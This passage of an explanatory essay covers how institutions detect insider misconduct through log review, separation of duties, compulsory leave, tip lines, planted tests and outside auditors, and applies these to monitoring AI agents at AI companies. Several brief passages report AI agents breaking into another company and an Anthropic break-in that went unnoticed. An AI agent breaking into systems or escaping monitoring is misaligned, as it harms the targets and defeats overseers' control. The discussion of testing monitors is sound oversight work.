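In March 2005 the immigration service asked why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police official. The same security officer helped write up this new complaint but didn't connect it with the first one until June. Headquarters treated the matter as possible misconduct, not spying. Nobody checked the log until early July. DOJ OIG reports that Aragoncillo had regularly searched for his own name and, in under three months, had printed or downloaded 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation on 13 July, within days of the check and eight months after his colleague's warning.

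She had done everything right, and the trace was in the log. Routine review would have fixed the third step, getting someone to look, without anyone having to suspect a colleague first. Some of the review rules could be very simple. For example, Hanssen and Aragoncillo both searched for their own names, and a computer can flag every such search at almost no cost. Most of the people flagged would probably be curious rather than guilty, so it makes sense to read the rest of their searches before doing anything else.

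Log review fails when reviewers get tired. Most alerts are false, and someone who reads them all day will start to skim, so some managers limit this work to about a third of each person's time. A dishonest employee can also use regular reports of unusual activity to learn what to avoid.

Bank records are another log that employers could read, with permission. According to DOJ OIG, Hanssen said after his arrest that a serious programme of financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. Such a programme would have been much less useful against Ana Montes, who took almost no money from Cuba. DOJ OIG knew of no evidence that Aragoncillo had received large sums either.

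### Making a second person necessary

Separation of duties means that no single employee can start, approve and record the same transaction. This fixes the first step by creating a second record that the culprit doesn't control. If Barings had taken the settlement office away from Nick Leeson, someone else would have had to compare his trades with the exchange's figures.

Two people can defeat this check by working together. In the cases ACFE collected, the median loss was $55,000 for frauds with one culprit and $324,000 for those with three or more. The second person may also approve everything without reading it, especially with hundreds of items to sign. Having two people do one person's job roughly doubles its labour cost, so institutions tend to reserve the check for a few dangerous tasks.

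Compulsory leave is a cheaper way to bring in a second person. In 1996 the Federal Reserve advised banks to require people in sensitive posts to be away for at least two consecutive weeks each year. Many frauds need constant attention, and a stand-in may open a letter or receive a call that the culprit would have intercepted. Jérôme Kerviel, who had to keep replacing his false trades, took only a few days off in 2007. Refusing to take holidays was also among the warning signs associated with the longest frauds in ACFE's data.

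The check fails if the absent employee's work waits until they return, or if they can log in from home. It also does little against a thief who copies files once and has no ongoing scheme to maintain. Xuechen Li, for example, allegedly took xAI's secrets in a single day.

### What the fraud statistics can show

Tip lines fix the fifth step, getting a suspicion to someone with the power to act. Their reputation comes largely from ACFE's figures on how frauds were first detected.

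| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% or less | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Automated monitoring | 5% or less | 7 months | $138,000 |
| Surveillance | 5% or less | 6 months | $66,000 |
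| External audit | 5% or less | 18 months | $334,000 |
| Notification by police | 5% or less | 24 months | $500,000 |

The losses come from ACFE's detailed statistical table. One ACFE chart gives different medians for several methods, so small differences mean little. Every internal check has usually failed to catch the fraud by the time the police call, so the long durations at the bottom of the table don't prove that police or external auditors are slow.

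A tip line is only one way to receive tips. People who reported outside formal channels most often told their direct supervisor (32%). Customers supplied 21% of tips and vendors 11%, so a line open only to employees would miss many.

ACFE also compares victims that had a given control with victims that didn't:

| Control | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|
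| Surprise audits | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Hotline | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |

The last row is a reason to distrust the others. The 12% of victims without a code of conduct probably lacked many other controls too, and it's hard to believe that a code alone halves what people steal. Comparing victims with and without hotlines also partly compares large and small employers, since only 24% of victims with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, against 85% of larger ones.

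ACFE's sampling method adds to the problem. ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. The investigation had to be complete and the examiner reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The sample therefore excludes undetected frauds and employers whose controls prevented fraud altogether. A control could also lower the median loss without saving any money. For example, if surprise audits uncover small thefts that other firms never notice, the median known fraud will be smaller at firms with surprise audits.

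Fraud training is associated with a much smaller increase in employee tips than ACFE reports. One of its headline claims is that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% hadn't. But 67% of all the victim organizations trained their employees. Allowing for that, trained workforces produced only about 1.2 times as many tips as untrained ones (0.71/0.67 divided by 0.29/0.33). Training is cheap, so it may still be worth having.

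Surprise audits and data monitoring probably help, because they are associated with large differences in losses and it's easy to see how they would work. The figures are much too weak to conclude that these checks cut losses by half.

### Planted tests

A planted test gives a hit rate, which none of these statistics do. The institution slips fake cases into a monitor's normal work and counts how many the monitor catches. If the monitor gets quick feedback, the tests also keep rare cases familiar, which repairs the fourth step, recognizing the trace as suspicious.

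Airports have the most experience with planted tests. Many use software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, a message explains that it was a test. Screeners probably need the practice. In 2013 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that newly trained US airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, as untrained volunteers do. In earlier experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

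Projected images only test whether a screener can read an X-ray, while undercover tests cover the whole checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The year before, screeners had found more than 2,200 guns in carry-on bags, but without the tests nobody could have told whether that was most of the guns or a small fraction.

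An accounts office could do the same with false invoices. If it plants 50 in a year and catches 40, its estimated hit rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If it plants 10 and catches 8, the range is roughly 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use. AI companies have an advantage because they can plant thousands of transcripts for very little money. They can also hire people to attack the monitor, and METR lists a project in which it did this to Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents.

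The result only applies to cases like the planted ones. Planting bad code written by other models won't show how well a model judges its own code. An insider who has learned how the checks work will also be harder to catch than a planted case written by the audit department.

Tests can hide real misconduct too. Staff who know that many alarms are drills can easily mistake a real one for a drill. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, when responders traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Tests can also go wrong. In January 2010, Slovak police hid real explosives in a passenger's luggage to test airport security, then failed to remove them. He unknowingly carried them on a flight to Dublin, and Irish police briefly arrested him.

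### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that everyone inside has an interest in explaining away. How much this helps depends on who pays them, who decides what they see, and who may publish the result. External auditors of company accounts, whom the client normally pays, found 5% or less of the frauds in ACFE's data, although 83% of the victims had external auditors. Finding fraud isn't an auditor's main task, but the figure is a reason not to expect too much from an annual visit.

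METR's reviews of AI companies give the reviewer more freedom. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions. METR is a non-profit, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. A reviewer that depends on a company for access may hesitate to annoy it, even if the company doesn't pay the reviewer. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that such hesitation affected some of their wording.

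A review also covers only one point in time. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its first risk assessment exercise to February and March 2026. That exercise didn't reveal Anthropic's January break-in, which came to light only in August, when staff gathered transcripts for METR. This is a good argument for letting reviewers choose their own sample instead of accepting one the company has prepared.

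In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published what they found. A competitor has the skill to find faults and some motive to report them, although it also knows that the other side is writing a report about it. The companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have revealed what agents were doing inside either company.

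The White House accord of September 2026 leaves more to the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No published deadline covers what the auditors may see or publish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulation.

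A company that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as the Gujarat factories were before their auditing system changed. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. That is a long wait, given that AI agents went from a first note on a message board to breaking into another company in two months.

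From January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This requirement repairs the fifth step by sending the news outside the company. But it wouldn't have made much difference in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI disclosed its part the day after discovering it. The long delay came before the discovery, while nobody had understood the evidence. A reporting deadline can even give a company a small reason not to look closely for incidents, since it can't report one it hasn't noticed.

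### False accusations and slower work

Each check produces false alarms, and they add up. Suppose an employer runs five independent checks a year, each of which flags 1% of honest staff. Together they will flag about 5% of honest employees at least once in a year, and about 40% over ten years. An employer can tolerate that if a flag leads to a ten-minute review of a log, but not if it leads to a suspension.

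The FBI expanded its polygraph testing after Hanssen's arrest. According to the DOJ OIG, 18,384 people were subject to random or periodic tests by 2005, up from 550 in 2001, and the bureau carried out 4,721 tests between 2002 and 2005. If everyone tested had been loyal, they would still have failed about 18 of those tests at the strict setting in the National Research Council's example, and about 755 at the sensitive setting.

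Britain's Post Office shows how much harm false accusations can do. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local branches were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting, mostly because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. Many of the accused had paid the supposed shortfalls out of their own savings, and some went to prison. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions. The Post Office had a log and people who read it, but it trusted the log far too much. When a new computer system seems to reveal hundreds of thieves among people with clean records, a fault in the system is at least as likely as theft. This would have been easier to see if the investigators had compared the cases.

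Checks can make staff less candid, and this effect is harder to measure than delays. People who fear a heavy response stop reporting small worries, as some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues did, and most tips start as small worries. The delays arise because someone has to cover for a clerk on compulsory leave, a second engineer has to approve a change, or a training run has to stop while staff investigate an alert. Institutions can reduce both problems by checking most where the damage could be greatest. DOJ OIG recommended this for FBI employees with unusually broad access, because Hanssen had faced no more scrutiny than colleagues with far less access.

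### Does monitoring make people more honest?

Checks may also change how much misconduct occurs. In a field experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied a telephone fundraising company whose staff could earn more by claiming pledges that nobody had made. The company normally called some donors back to check. When the company appeared to catch fewer false claims, some employees cheated more, but a substantial share didn't change their behaviour.

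Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found a larger benefit in 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Identifiable theft fell by about 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. The gain in revenue was worth far more than the reduction in theft, perhaps because waiters put more effort into selling once they could no longer steal easily.

Other studies link monitoring to more misconduct. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property and steal equipment. Because employers may monitor more where misconduct is already common, the researchers also ran an experiment with about 200 people. Those who were told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. Thiel attributes this to people feeling less responsible for their own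 conduct when they are under surveillance. The effect was weaker when they thought they were being treated fairly. A 2022 meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel and colleagues found a very small positive correlation between electronic monitoring and misconduct (about 0.09), and essentially none between monitoring and performance.

These results may differ because the employers monitored different things. The restaurant software flagged specific transactions that were hard to explain innocently, while a lot of workplace monitoring records everything an employee does. If so, an employer should log access to its most sensitive files but not track keystrokes or toilet breaks. But the studies mostly concern petty theft and cheating for small sums. An intelligence officer who expects to go to prison if caught may respond very differently, and researchers can't test that with an experiment.
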